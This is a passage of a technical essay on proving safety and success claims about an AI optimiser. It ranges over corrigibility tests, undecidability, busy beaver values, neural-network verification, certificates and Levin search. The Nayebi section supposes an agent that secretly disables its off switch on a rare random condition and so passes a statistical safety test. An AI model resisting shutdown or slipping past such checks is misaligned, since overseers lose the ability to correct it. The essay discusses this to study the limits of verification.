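where $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and $C(t)$ is a cost that keeps growing with time until it exceeds any possible reward. They describe this as a guarantee of eventual halting, which goes too far. The formula ensures that running on indefinitely scores badly. A system that optimises imperfectly might run on anyway. A counter that ends the run after $T$ steps works whatever the system prefers, so it gives the laboratory a much simpler proof.

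Suppose $S$ has such a counter, receives nothing except the description of its task, and makes no random choices. Then it has only one possible run, and anyone can decide the success claim by letting $S$ run for $T$ steps. But this amounts to switching the system on, and the laboratory wanted to know the result beforehand. If $S$ also receives messages during its work, the number of possible runs doubles with each bit. With 300 bits of messages, or about 38 characters of text, there are $2^{300}$ cases, far too many to check one by one. The amount of computation needed to decide finite cases therefore matters as much as the fact that they are decidable.

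Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, appears to offer a way to use a time limit that takes less computation. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by people. Nayebi first proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that stays idle unless a given program stops, in which case it misbehaves. Nayebi then fixes a horizon of $H$ interaction steps and claims that a randomised algorithm can decide whether the probability of a violation within $H$ steps is exactly zero. The algorithm's running time is polynomial, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

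The proof establishes a weaker result, which may still be worth knowing, that the algorithm can rule out frequent violations of corrigibility but not rare ones. The algorithm simulates many runs, adds random noise to each result to protect private data, and reports "safe" if the average is below one quarter. An agent that violates corrigibility in one run out of a hundred would nearly always pass.

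A better test is unlikely to fix this. An agent could pick one of the $2^{300}$ molecules at random and disable its off switch only if the molecule passes the laboratory's test. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when no molecule passes. A fast algorithm that could always determine whether an agent's probability of misbehaving is zero could also quickly determine whether a solution exists in any search where candidates are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. Nayebi's test would report that the agent is safe even if $10^{60}$ molecules passed, because a random choice would still pick one of them less than once in $10^{30}$ runs.

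### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and the return of the infinite

Gumbau Mezquita answers Melo and colleagues, arguing that their restriction to finite machines only moves the difficulty elsewhere. The main evidence is a theorem published in 1950 by the Soviet logician Boris Trakhtenbrot. It concerns sentences of first-order logic, which describe objects and the relations between them with phrases such as "for every object" and "there is an object". A finite structure is a finite collection of objects and a record of which relations hold between them, such as ten computers and a list of which are connected. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

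The proof again starts from the halting problem. For any program $M$, one can write a sentence that describes a complete record of a run of $M$, including the order of the moments, the contents of the memory at each moment, the rules of $M$, and the fact that $M$ stops at some moment. A finite structure can satisfy this sentence only if $M$ stops, since a finite record cannot contain an endless run. If $M$ never stops, the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure. If some algorithm could list all sentences that are true in every finite structure, one could solve the halting problem by running $M$ alongside that algorithm until either $M$ stopped or the negation appeared in the list.

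Gumbau Mezquita argues that a general AI needs this kind of universal guarantee because it has to be safe on any finite hardware and in any finite environment. The laboratory can avoid the issue if its world model contains only environments up to some fixed size. Even without such a bound, Trakhtenbrot's theorem allows proofs of individual sentences. For example, it is easy to prove that every non-empty finite queue has somebody at the front. The theorem rules out a method that works for all sentences, much as Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs.

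Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search settles the matter for one fixed structure, but adds that the task is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. The paper concludes that some specifications have no "sub-exponential" checking method, assuming that some problems in PSPACE can't be solved in polynomial time. That assumption rules out only polynomial methods, so the argument doesn't exclude a method that takes $n^{\log n}$ steps on a problem of size $n$, which is slower than any polynomial but much faster than an exponential. PSPACE-hardness also describes how running time grows over a family of ever larger problems, so it doesn't determine how long it takes to verify any one system.

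Gumbau Mezquita concludes from these results that no verifier can be always right, able to settle every case, and fast all at once. This seems correct as a claim about verifiers for all systems. But the laboratory can give up settling every case, because its verifier only has to succeed on $S$ and may answer "don't know" about nearly everything else.

The extension to self-modifying systems is less convincing. Gumbau Mezquita starts from the theorem that no algorithm can predict in general whether a system's next change to itself will preserve its safety status. The paper concludes that no algorithm can do so even for systems already certified as safe, and that lasting certificates are possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. The paper's own example of the theorem shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, a system counts as safe if it returns an output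 for every input, and the modification deletes its output for every input except 0. The next version of a certified system is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" when asked whether the change preserves safety is right for every certified system. The undecidable part of the example is whether an uncertified system was safe to begin with.

A system also doesn't have to stop changing to be proved safe. For example, suppose the first version of a program returns 3 for every input, and each later version returns a number 2 larger than the version before. The program never stops changing, but a one-line proof shows that no version ever returns an even number. The theorem requires a modification rule that would make at least one safe program unsafe. We can meet that requirement by adding an exception to the rule, for instance that it replaces a program that always returns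 1 with one that always returns 2. The sequence that starts at 3 never reaches this exception.

Gumbau Mezquita also shows that a series of programs can pass the finite test at every stage even though every version is faulty. If the test at stage $t$ covers the inputs from 0 to $t$, version $t$ can behave correctly on exactly those inputs and wrongly on all larger ones. This is a good reason to distrust a perfect test record for a system that keeps changing. It is a weaker objection to proofs, because a proof can use the program's code instead of sampling its behaviour.

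Gumbau Mezquita accepts in the paper that the theorem may not apply to self-modification if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though $S$ would then lose some capacity for self-improvement. A laboratory that wanted more freedom could let $S$ adopt any change that $S$ can prove safe, but Löb's theorem complicates that design because it limits what a formal system can prove about the soundness of its own proofs.

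### Small programs that run forever

A program can be finite, and even tiny, while the question about it is infinite. The clearest examples are Turing machines, the simplified computers that Turing used in his proof. Each has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite number of states. A rule for each combination of state and symbol fixes what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. A machine with five states and two symbols has only ten rules.

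In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver game, in which the goal is to find a small Turing machine that runs for as long as possible on a blank tape before stopping. $S(n)$ is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol machine with $n$ states can take before stopping. Anyone who knew $S(n)$ could find out whether an $n$-state machine ever stops on a blank tape by running it for $S(n)$ steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. No algorithm can compute $S(n)$ for all $n$, since it would solve the halting problem. But each value is a specific whole number, and mathematicians have proved some of them: $S(1)=1$, $S(2)=6$, $S(3)=21$ and $S(4)=107$.

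Alfonseca and colleagues used this game to show how hard containment would be. When they wrote, the five-state case was still open. About 40 machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. They reasoned that a superintelligent machine would be harder to analyse than these small machines. Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

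That prediction failed. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that $S(5) = 47{,}176{,}870$, and the proof checker Coq verified the whole argument. The proof establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. Almost all of its general methods look for a set of situations that includes the starting one, that the machine's rules never lead out of, and in which the machine never stops. Such a set proves that the machine runs forever without anybody having to follow the run. None of the general methods worked on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps, so simulation alone would never have revealed the pattern.

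The same technique can prove a harm claim that has no time limit, if one replaces "stops" with "takes a forbidden action". But no collection of techniques works for every machine, and even small machines can be hard to settle. bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the collaboration behind the five-state proof, reports that researchers were still reducing the list of unresolved six-state machines in February 2026. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that stops only if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Proving that it runs forever would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

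For some somewhat larger machines, the standard axioms of mathematics, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), cannot settle whether the machine ever stops. One can build a machine that works through all the proofs in ZF and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The record for the smallest known machine of this kind has fallen quickly. bbchallenge's wiki page *Logical independence* lists the records, starting with 7,910 states in 2016. The record was 432 states in August 2025 and fell four times in October 2026. Vladimir Reshetnikov reached 215 states on 21 October, with a proof formalised using the AI model Claude.

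If ZF is consistent, then for any particular number of steps it can prove that the 215-state machine is still running, because a complete record of the run up to that point serves as a proof. What it cannot prove is the single statement that covers every number of steps. With $B$ for the machine and $\vdash$ for "proves":

$$\text{for each } T: \ \ \mathrm{ZF} \vdash \text{“}B \text{ runs for more than } T \text{ steps”}$$

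$$\text{but} \quad \mathrm{ZF} \nvdash \text{“for every } T,\ B \text{ runs for more than } T \text{ steps”}$$

The laboratory's three claims are of the first kind, because each concerns what $S$ does within a fixed $T$. If the world model allows only finitely many environments, and a program can check the specification on a finished run, ZF can prove or refute each claim, whatever $S$ is. A record of every possible run always provides the proof or refutation, but it may be far too long to write down.

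## How long a proof about a finite computation must be

If $S$ makes no random choices and receives only its task description as input, the record of its run is a proof of what it does. Each line describes the state of the machine at one moment, and a proof checker only has to confirm that each line follows from the previous one by the machine's rules. The record proves the success claim if it shows $S$ naming a passing molecule by step $T$, and it proves the part of the harm claim that concerns actions if it contains no forbidden action.

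This proof is as long as the run. With $T = 10^{18}$ and 100 bytes per step, it would fill five million 20-terabyte hard drives. The laboratory also cannot write it without running $S$, so it needs a much shorter proof that people can find before the run.

### Why no shortcut works for every program

Running a program for $k$ steps answers the question of whether it stops within $k$ steps. But $k$ is short when written in binary. The number $10^{18}$ takes only 60 bits, and each further bit doubles the number of steps. The time this method takes therefore grows exponentially with the length of the question.

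EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in at most $2^{p(n)}$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the input and $p$ is some polynomial. The question of whether a program stops within $k$ steps is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is in this class and every other problem in the class translates quickly into it. To translate a problem, we take a program that solves it and change the program so that it stops if the answer is "yes" and loops forever if the answer is "no". We then ask whether the changed program stops within the time allowed. That time limit may be enormous, but in binary it has only about $p(n)$ digits.

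In 1965 Richard Stearns and Juris Hartmanis proved that programs with more time can solve more problems. It follows that some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time solution. A fast general method for predicting whether programs stop within $k$ steps would solve all of these problems in polynomial time, so none exists. This result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, unlike most claims that a problem is hard. The proof, like Turing's, uses a program that runs the supposed fast method on itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. Panigrahy and Sharan use the same approach to defeat a system that answers too quickly.

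This rules out a method that finds the answer quickly in every case. It doesn't rule out short proofs, since a proof can be short and still very hard to find. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. If every program that stops within $k$ steps had a short proof that it does, then EXPTIME would equal NP. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but hardly anyone expects them to be equal.

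### Simple facts with enormous proofs

For some statements, logicians can prove that every proof in a given formal system is extremely long. Gödel described this effect in 1936 in what is now called his speed-up theorem. A standard example for Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, is the sentence "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than $10^{10^{100}}$ symbols."

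Suppose the sentence had a proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols. The sentence would then be false, and its negation could be proved in Peano arithmetic by checking that proof, so Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is therefore true and has no proof that short. It does have a longer proof, which checks each of the finitely many strings with fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirms that none is a proof of the sentence.

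The argument in the last paragraph is only a few lines long because it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A formal system with this assumption as an axiom can prove the sentence briefly. The length of a proof therefore depends on the axioms as well as on the statement being proved.

A less contrived example is the statement, written $\mathrm{Con}_F(n)$, that a formal system $F$ has no proof of length at most $n$ that ends in a contradiction. For any fixed $n$, this can be checked by a finite search, but as *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) points out, the number of candidate proofs is exponential in $n$. For $n = 1{,}000$ bits, there are about $10^{301}$ strings to check.

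The logician Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether $F$ can prove this statement about itself without such a long search. According to Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Friedman showed that the shortest proof has a length of at least $n^{\delta}$ for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. Pudlák later proved that a polynomial length is enough for many systems, including Peano arithmetic and ZF:

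$$n^{\delta} \;\leq\; \text{length of the shortest proof of } \mathrm{Con}_F(n) \text{ in } F \;\leq\; p(n)$$

The short proof avoids the search. A proof of length $n$ can contain only formulas of limited complexity, and $F$ can define what it means for such formulas to be true. It can then prove that its axioms are true, that its rules lead only from true formulas to true formulas, and that a contradiction is not true. So no proof of that length can reach a contradiction. Truth here is what programmers call an "invariant", a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Most of the proofs about five-state Turing machines used invariants too.

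This applies to a machine that looks for a contradiction in ZF by trying all strings in order of length. In $2^{1000}$ steps, the machine cannot get past strings of about 1,000 bits. ZF therefore has a proof, of length polynomial in 1,000, that the machine is still running after $2^{1000}$ steps, whereas a record of the run would have $2^{1000}$ lines. So a proof that a machine runs for that many steps can be very short, even if ZF cannot prove that the machine runs forever.

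Stronger axioms shorten the proof further. If a system proves that $F$ is consistent, it gets $\mathrm{Con}_F(n)$ by filling in the number $n$, so the length of the proof grows only with the number of digits in $n$. Weaker axioms probably make the proof longer. Pudlák conjectures that for every system there is a stronger one such that the weaker system can't prove, in polynomial length, that the stronger one has no short contradictions. A proof of this conjecture would also show that P, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, differs from NP. Whether P differs from NP is a famous open problem, so the conjecture will probably be hard to prove.

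### Sorting by rule and recognising by training

These results concern worst cases. Many useful programs have short proofs because their structure supplies an invariant.

One example is a program that sorts a list of numbers by taking them one at a time and inserting each into its place among those already sorted. The sorted part starts with one number, so it is in order. Each later insertion keeps it in order, because the new number goes after every smaller one and before every larger one. By induction, the whole list is in order at the end. Sixty different numbers can arrive in about $8 \times 10^{81}$ orders, and this short argument covers all of them, as well as lists of every other length.

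The proof is easy to find because the programmer had this argument in mind, at least roughly, when writing the program. Nobody writes a neural network this way. Training adjusts its parameters, which may number in the billions, until its outputs score well on examples. The finished network might have a useful invariant, but no programmer put it there and training produces no record of it. Anyone who wants a short proof has to discover the structure afterwards, if there is any.

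### Splitting a network into cases

A common kind of neural network consists of layers of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant. It outputs the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore has two cases, so a network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ combinations of cases. Within any one combination, the whole network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyse.

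*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of neural networks with ReLU activations is NP-complete. If an input violates the property, running the network once on that input confirms it. If no input does, no known method gives a short proof of this in every case.

Despite this result, Katz and colleagues verified 45 networks from a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each had 300 ReLUs and thus up to $2^{300}$ combinations, as many as there are molecules in the laboratory's search. Their program proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. It could ignore many ReLUs during the search, which made the number of cases manageable.

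Current verifiers usually start from a range of inputs and calculate a range for every unit. Suppose a network adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and we want to prove that its output is at most 1 for all $x$ between $-1$ and 1. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so this method shows only that the sum is at most 2. If we split the inputs into negative and non-negative ones, one unit is always zero in each half, so the sum is at most 1. Verifiers repeat such splits until they have a proof, find a violation, or run out of time. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that for large networks people usually accept verifiers that are sound but incomplete. Such a verifier should never approve a false claim, but it may fail to settle a true one.

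### The 2026 verification competition

The best recent measurements come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run all the verifiers on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182.

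Its results on five groups of problems show how little the size of a network reveals about the difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that the claim covers | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | A region of the drone's possible states | 80 of 80 |
| Safety of control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | All states within fixed bounds | 12 of 12 |
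| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of speeds, distances and courses | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every colour value of one image | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all pixels of one image | 18 of 18 |

The competition's transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. Even so, α,β-CROWN did worse on them than on a network some 2,000 times larger. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed these transformer problems, leaving out those that a basic method could prove easily, and the time limit was 100 seconds per problem. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This may be a real advance, but the test set contains few violations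 that could expose a false proof, and the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problems.

The results for VGG16 are also narrow, because a proof that small changes to one photograph of a dog don't change its classification implies nothing about other photographs. The proofs that cover every state of a system are about networks with a few thousand parameters and two to six inputs.

Most of these verdicts also fall short of the laboratory's own standard, a proof that an independent program can check. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring verifiers to output such proofs is a longer-term goal. For now, people mostly have to trust the verifier, and verifiers make mistakes. The organisers counted one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round results when they run a network, so a proof about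 the idealised network may not hold for the real one in borderline cases.

Over two months, two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code write Vibecheck, the verifier that came second. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers counted no wrong answers. This strong record is a reason to trust the verifier, but it comes from tests rather than from proofs that anyone can check.

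*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that treats a language model as a black box must, in the worst case, query it on every text up to the chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of length 20. To do better, a verifier needs a set of inputs with a simple description, such as a fixed grammar, and a way to use that description in the proof.

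Looking inside the model helps, but so far only with small parts of it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guaranteed bounds on attention in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but not on what the model can write. Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each position in a text draws on the others, and the bounds apply to single layers near the start of the model.

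### Shorter proofs with weaker conclusions

If people understood how a network works, they might be able to replace most of the cases in a proof with an argument. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on a task small enough to check every input. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 17 million) possible inputs.

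The researchers then worked out how the networks do it. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies the number that gets the most attention. The researchers turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies, each of which produces a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. Each proof contains a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this type, and a record of that calculation for the network in question. The record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, but it can be much shorter than the record of a program that tests every input.

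| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the network on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Treat the parts of the network separately and consider only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95% |
| Use more of the explanation of how attention and copying work | $2^{21}$ | 70% |

The middle strategy needs about four million times fewer operations than the exhaustive one, and the accuracy it guarantees is only five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more, for a much smaller saving in operations. Some of the other short proofs guarantee an accuracy of only 0.0003%, which is useless.

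Gross and colleagues trace much of the loss to parts of the network that look like noise. These parts hardly affect the network's actual performance, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. Anyone who doesn't know that two small errors cancel out must assume that they add up.

An average is also the wrong kind of guarantee for many claims about harm. A proof that the network is at least 95% accurate still allows it to be wrong on about 800,000 of the 17 million inputs, and doesn't show which ones. If a single wrong answer could cause serious harm, the laboratory would need a proof that covers every input.

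Gross and colleagues had to devise their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up, outlines how to automate this work. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of simpler features. The proof bounds the difference between this description and the real activity, one layer at a time:

$$e_l \;\leq\; K_l \, e_{l-1} + d_l$$

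Here $e_l$ is the greatest possible error after layer $l$, $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an earlier error, and $d_l$ is the new error the layer adds. Such bounds can grow quickly. If each layer could double the earlier error and add 0.01, the bound after 20 layers would exceed 10,000, even if the real errors stayed tiny.

The researchers tried the method on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They obtained meaningful bounds within single layers of one type, but the bound for the whole model was too weak to guarantee anything. Better explanations may help. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that a more detailed account of how networks learn certain algebraic operations gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

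The most capable AI systems are far larger than any of these networks. Their developers rarely publish the sizes, but Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. VGG16 has about one 7,000th as many, and the networks in the study by Gross and colleagues have only about 8,000 each, less than one 100-millionth as many. An optimiser built on such a model would also run it repeatedly, with each output affecting the next input, whereas the competition mostly concerns a single use. If the laboratory's $S$ were such a system, the short proofs feasible today would be about the ordinary code around the model, such as the counter that stops the run after $T$ steps.

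## Checking the answer instead of proving the solver

If $S$ contains a neural network with a trillion parameters, nobody today could prove that $S$ will find a passing molecule within $T$ steps. But the laboratory does not need that proof if it is willing to wait until $S$ outputs a molecule and then run its test program on it. If the program returns "pass", $S$ has succeeded, however it found the molecule.

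A certificate is extra output that lets a simple program check that an answer is right. The program can check a passing molecule from its 300-bit description alone, but it needs a certificate for the answer "no molecule passes", because testing one molecule doesn't rule out the others.

The laboratory can also put a filter around $S$, like the one Melo and colleagues propose, so that a molecule leaves the computer only after passing the test. The laboratory can then prove beforehand that the system will never output a molecule that fails the test, but it can't prove that the system will output any molecule at all.

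With a good check, even a very unreliable solver is useful. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that in a Google DeepMind project on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, graders found only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions "meaningfully correct". A reliable check would keep those 13 and reject the other 187.

### Splitting the numbers up to 7825

A Pythagorean triple consists of three whole numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. The boolean Pythagorean triples problem is to determine whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. If 3 and 4 are in the first group, 5 has to go into the second. But 5 also forms a triple with 12 and 13, so 12 and 13 cannot both be in the second group. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for a solution, and by 2015 others had found a split that works up to 7664.

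*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that a split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7825. There are more than $10^{2355}$ ways to divide 7825 numbers between two groups, which is too many to try.

They began with a list of constraints, one for each triple, saying that its three numbers must not all be in the same group. If a number appeared in only one constraint, they could ignore that constraint, because they could always satisfy it by placing that number last. Repeating this step left 3,745 numbers. The two groups are interchangeable, so the researchers could put 2520 in the first group. One program then divided the problem into a million cases by fixing the groups of some of the numbers, and divided those into billions of smaller cases. A second program, the solver,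 worked through them.

A solver of this kind always finishes eventually, but no theorem gave a useful limit on how long this one would take. After trial runs, the researchers estimated it would need 300,000 processor hours. They then adjusted several constants by hand in the rule that chooses which number to fix next, and the total fell to about 35,000 hours. With 800 processors, the job took about two days.

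The certificate for 7824 is the split itself, which a computer can check in about a second. For 7825, it is an almost 200-terabyte proof that no split exists. Most lines of this proof add a constraint. To check a new constraint, a program assumes it is violated and follows the forced moves, such as placing 5 in the second group if 3 and 4 are in the first, until two of them conflict. Some additions, such as putting 2520 in the first group, don't follow from the earlier constraints. For these, the program applies a slightly more complicated test, which ensures that if there were solutions before, at least one remains. The proof ends in a contradiction, so there were no solutions to begin with.

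Checking this proof took about 16,000 processor hours, almost half as many as solving the problem. Even a simple checker may therefore need a lot of computing time. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file that lists the cases, so that others don't have to download the full proof. Anyone can use the file to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours.

People have to trust the checker and the 19-line program that turns the original question into constraints, but not the solver or its hand-tuned constants. A bad choice of constants would have wasted time, but it could not have made an invalid proof pass the check.

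In every valid split of the numbers up to 7824, 5180 and 5865 are in one group, and 625 and 7800 are in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7825, so 7825 fits in neither group, and the numbers up to 7825 have no valid split. The only known way to prove that these four numbers are always placed like this is an enormous search.

### Searches that provably succeed

Nobody proved in advance that the triples solver would finish in time. There are proofs that some other programs will succeed on every problem whose answers are easy to check, but the running time they guarantee is too long to be useful.

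The first such program was a search that the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973. It runs all possible programs side by side and checks everything they output until it finds a correct answer. A simple version numbers the programs and runs them one step at a time in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 every fourth, and program 3 every eighth. Levin's own version gives a program of $l$ bits a fraction $2^{-l}$ of the total time.

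The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that some program of length $l$ finds an answer in $t$ steps, including the time to check it. After $2^l \times t$ steps in total, the search has given this program its $t$ steps, so it has found the answer unless another program found one earlier:

$$\text{time of Levin's search} \;\leq\; 2^{l} \cdot t$$

Nobody needs to know which program it is or to have proved anything about it. A neural network that finds good molecules counts as much as any other program, even if nobody understands how it finds them.

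For $l = 1000$, the factor $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$. If a program of that length found a molecule in one second, the theorem would guarantee only that Levin's search finds one within about $3 \times 10^{293}$ years. The search would finish much earlier, because a program that prints a passing molecule need not be much longer than 300 bits. If that program were 320 bits long, the limit would be $2^{320}$ times the time needed to print and test one molecule, or about a million times as long as testing every molecule in order.

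With $T = 10^{18}$ steps, the theorem guarantees success only if a very short and fast program exists. For example, a 40-bit program, about five characters of text, would have to find the molecule within about 900,000 steps.

Marcus Hutter found a way to replace the factor $2^l$ with 5. He first described it in 2001 in *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*, and *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) gives the full analysis. The algorithm starts from a formal specification of what to compute, which can be a slow program that computes it. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that the main idea is to search through proofs rather than programs.

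The algorithm divides its time between three processes. The first, with 10% of the time, goes through all proofs in a formal system and collects every program for which it finds a proof that the program meets the specification within a stated time limit. The second, also with 10%, computes these time limits for the given input. The third, with 80%, runs the program with the lowest limit found so far for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches to another program whenever the second process finds one with a lower limit.

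Hutter proves that for every program $p$ with such a proof, and every input $x$,

$$\text{time}(x) \;\leq\; 5\,t_p(x) + d_p\,\tau_p(x) + c_p$$

Here $t_p(x)$ is the proven time limit of $p$, and $\tau_p(x)$ is the time needed to calculate it. The numbers $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on $p$ but not on $x$. Suppose the specification is the schoolbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers, which takes about $2n^3$ operations. A faster known method takes a constant times $n^{2.81}$. For large enough tables, Hutter's algorithm would take little more than five times the proven limit of the faster method, even if nobody had supplied that method.

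The constants are enormous. If $L$ is the length in bits of the shortest proof about $p$, Hutter's estimates are

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(p) + l(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,L+1} \cdot O(L^2)$$

where $l(p)$ and $l(t_p)$ are the lengths of the program and of the formula for its time limit, and $O(L^2)$ means at most a fixed multiple of $L^2$. For $L = 1000$, and with that multiple set to 1, $c_p$ is about $9 \times 10^{308}$ steps, or $3 \times 10^{283}$ years on a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second. For a program of 1,000 bits the real figure would be higher, since the last line of the proof contains the whole program and the proof is therefore longer than 1,000 bits.

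The factor of 5 thus matters only for inputs so large that even the best program takes an extremely long time. The laboratory has one problem of one size, so the constant would slow it down and it would never benefit from the small factor. Hutter's algorithm also uses only programs with proofs of their correctness and speed. The computer scientist Manuel Blum discovered that some problems have no fastest program, because every program for them can be improved. Restricting the algorithm to proven programs avoids this difficulty, but it also excludes a neural network that works for reasons nobody understands.

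The claim that nobody can prove the success of a powerful optimiser is false for problems with checkable answers, provided there is no time limit. Levin's search, a short program, provably solves every such problem that any program can solve. This doesn't contradict Legg's theorem about predictors, because a predictor never gets a final check. A program that has matched the first million symbols of a sequence may still be wrong about the next one, whereas Levin's search can stop as soon as a molecule passes the check.

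With a time limit $T$, the laboratory can prove only that the search succeeds if some program of length $l$ finds a passing molecule in $t$ steps and $2^l \cdot t$ is at most $T$. Nobody knows whether a program that short and fast exists, and the laboratory can't find out by studying the code of Levin's search, because the answer depends on the problem rather than the solver.

These proofs of success also don't help with the harm claim. Levin's search runs every program it can, including programs that would do damage if they had access to a network, so the laboratory would need a separate proof that they have no such access. Hutter's algorithm runs only programs with proofs, but those proofs cover only outputs and running times.

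### Seventeen million lines of Lean

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement and can't be settled by finding a single object that a computer could test. For these problems, a formal proof can serve as the certificate. The largest recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859.

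Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI model. Alpöge suggested directions and Claude developed arguments, increasingly on its own. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge admitted to publishing it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

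A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof is correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had established four things:

- The formal statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The 17 million lines compile without errors.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
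- Several independent programs accept every step of the proof.

The first point was easier to establish because people had written the formal statement before there was a proof to check against it. Loeffler and Stoll had described the statement the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The final checks were also quick. One checking program accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in about three, according to a Japanese news report, HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

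But a checker can also have faults. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that we can trust a proof only as much as the verifier that checked it, and that this verifier needs its own verifier, and so on without end. He concludes that certainty is impossible and that people can only make errors less likely.

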